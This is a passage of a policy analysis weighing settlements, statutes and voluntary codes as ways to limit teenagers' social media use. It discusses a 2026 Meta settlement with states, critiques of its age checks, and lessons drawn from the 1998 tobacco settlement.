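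State attorneys general could meet much of the objection by publishing any settlement that will limit what millions of people can see or say, and taking public comments for 60 days before a court approves it. The Justice Department normally has to do this when it settles a federal antitrust case. Sixty days would have added little to a process that took 40 months.

### What each side prefers

Many advocates for children want statutes because a settlement depends on what a defendant will accept. In *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), EPIC, a privacy research group that supports such laws, sees value in an enforceable minimum. It also points out that most of the settlement's terms resemble duties in state laws or features Meta already claimed to offer, and that none restricts the use of behavioural data to keep people in the app.

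EPIC's model statute would let a platform personalise feeds only from preferences that users have expressed, unless an adult opts in to further personalisation. Because this limit would apply to everyone by default, only adults who wanted to opt in would have to prove their age. Meta would have been very unlikely to agree to that in a settlement. A trial can also produce evidence that helps legislators. Holly Grosshans of Common Sense Media told Jackson that she would have preferred this trial to continue so that the public could hear what Meta knew.

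Attorneys general defend settlements mainly by arguing that they provide certainty. New Mexico won its case and got stricter rules on contact, but Meta plans to appeal. The settling states have guaranteed money and terms that start on fixed dates. A state that had waited for a final verdict might have got stronger terms in 2030, after today's 15-year-olds had become adults, or no terms at all. Attorneys general also present the deal as one step in a longer campaign. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Dave Sunday, said "our battle does not end here", according to Calvert.

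Meta (2026) argues for a single industry standard, which would spare teenagers different limits in each app and companies different rules in each state. The concern about conflicting rules is justified, since New York's error limits and the settlement use different age groups. Companies also prefer voluntary tools because they can adjust them quickly and parents can adapt them to each child. But a single standard could be weak in every app and state, and companies' voluntary promises have lasted best when they required little change.

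Civil liberties groups care less about whether the rules come from a code, a settlement or a statute than about the age check. In *Meta's $17 Billion Settlement is a Bad Deal for Teens*, Greene (2026) objects on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation that every user, adult or minor, has to go through a "rights-threatening age estimation process". Kosseff adds that the Supreme Court has protected anonymous speech since 1960, when it recognised that persecuted groups may be able to criticise their rulers only anonymously. People who fear exposure may stay silent rather than trust a promise to delete a passport photo.

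This argument applies equally to a code, a statute or a settlement. It is a weak argument against private-by-default accounts or notification limits that a company applies to everyone. Legislators who take it seriously should start with protections that don't depend on age and require proof of age only from people who want to switch them off.

### Has the settlement slowed down legislation?

A settlement could displace legislation by letting a company argue that the problem is solved. It could also speed up legislation by showing that a rule is practical. There is little evidence of either effect so far.

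Fifteen days after Meta settled, Governor Newsom signed California's chatbot law, SB 1119, and a social media law that goes further than the settlement on infinite scroll and autoplay. New York's chatbot law followed in October. The settlement didn't stop these laws, but it probably didn't produce them either, because California's bills must have been almost finished by August and New York's legislature usually ends its session in June.

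Before the settlement, a dispute in Congress over whether federal law should override state law was already delaying a children's online safety law. State legislatures will be a better test of the settlement's influence, and most of them start new sessions in 2027. The settlement will have worked as a model if several states copy the two-hour limit or the error limits for age checks.

Meta's extra payment could encourage states to settle instead of legislating. The payment also depends on Meta's richest rivals owing the states comparable sums, and a law on night blocks wouldn't make them owe that money. Another settlement would therefore bring a state more money, even if a statute would protect teenagers on more apps.

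Calvert calls the deal "a 10-year experiment". Legislators would learn more from it if the states could publish the full audit reports.

### What happened after the tobacco settlement

In November 1998, 46 states settled with the four largest American cigarette companies for about $206 billion over 25 years. The companies gave up billboards, cartoon characters and branded merchandise, and paid for a national foundation that ran anti-smoking campaigns. They also raised prices by 45 cents a pack almost immediately, which probably discouraged some teenagers from smoking.

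The share of high school students who smoked fell from 36% in 1997 to 22% in 2003. The tobacco settlement doesn't account for the whole decline, since states also raised tobacco taxes and ran their own anti-smoking campaigns. Even so, no one should expect a two-hour limit on two apps to reduce teenage distress by nearly as much.

The settlement's advertising terms also achieved what a law could not. Massachusetts had tried to ban outdoor tobacco advertising near schools and playgrounds. In 2001 the Supreme Court struck down those rules, partly because of federal law on cigarette advertising and partly under the First Amendment. The cigarette companies still had to give up billboards because they had agreed to do so in the settlement.

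The states could not settle every tobacco issue without Congress. An earlier deal, in 1997, would have confirmed the power of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to regulate tobacco, but it needed an act of Congress, and the Senate's bill failed in June 1998. The states then made a narrower agreement that did not need Congress. In 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that the FDA had no power to regulate tobacco, and Congress did not grant it until 2009. The states' agreement may have reduced the pressure on Congress, but the bill had already failed when they signed. Recommendation algorithms and data use, which the Meta settlement leaves largely alone, could similarly remain unregulated for a decade.

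The clearest warning about settlements is how states used their tobacco money. From 2000 to 2005, they allocated about 30% of it to health care, 23% to budget shortfalls and less than 4% to tobacco control, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress. If California spent 3.5% of its minimum $1.5 billion from Meta on teenagers' mental health, they would get about $5 million a year for ten years. New Mexico, with about a twentieth of California's population, would get an average of $113 million a year for treatment and prevention if its order survives the appeal, because the judge specified how the state must use the money. An attorney general who wants settlement money to reach teenagers should write that purpose into the judgment.

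### Matching the rule to the instrument

It makes sense to seek a night block through a settlement first and a statute second. A settlement can bind the largest company now, and its results can help a legislature defend a wider law. The statute should let parents lift the block and avoid exemptions for particular subjects.

Error limits for age checks belong in a code that a regulator can tighten as the technology improves. Rules that stop strangers from messaging teenagers belong in a statute, because an adult looking for a victim can otherwise choose the app with the weakest defaults. Rules for hiding like counts should stay in settlements and voluntary codes unless a higher court disagrees with the Ninth Circuit. Clipwell could close its feed to teenagers at midnight as early as next week, without waiting for any of these rules.
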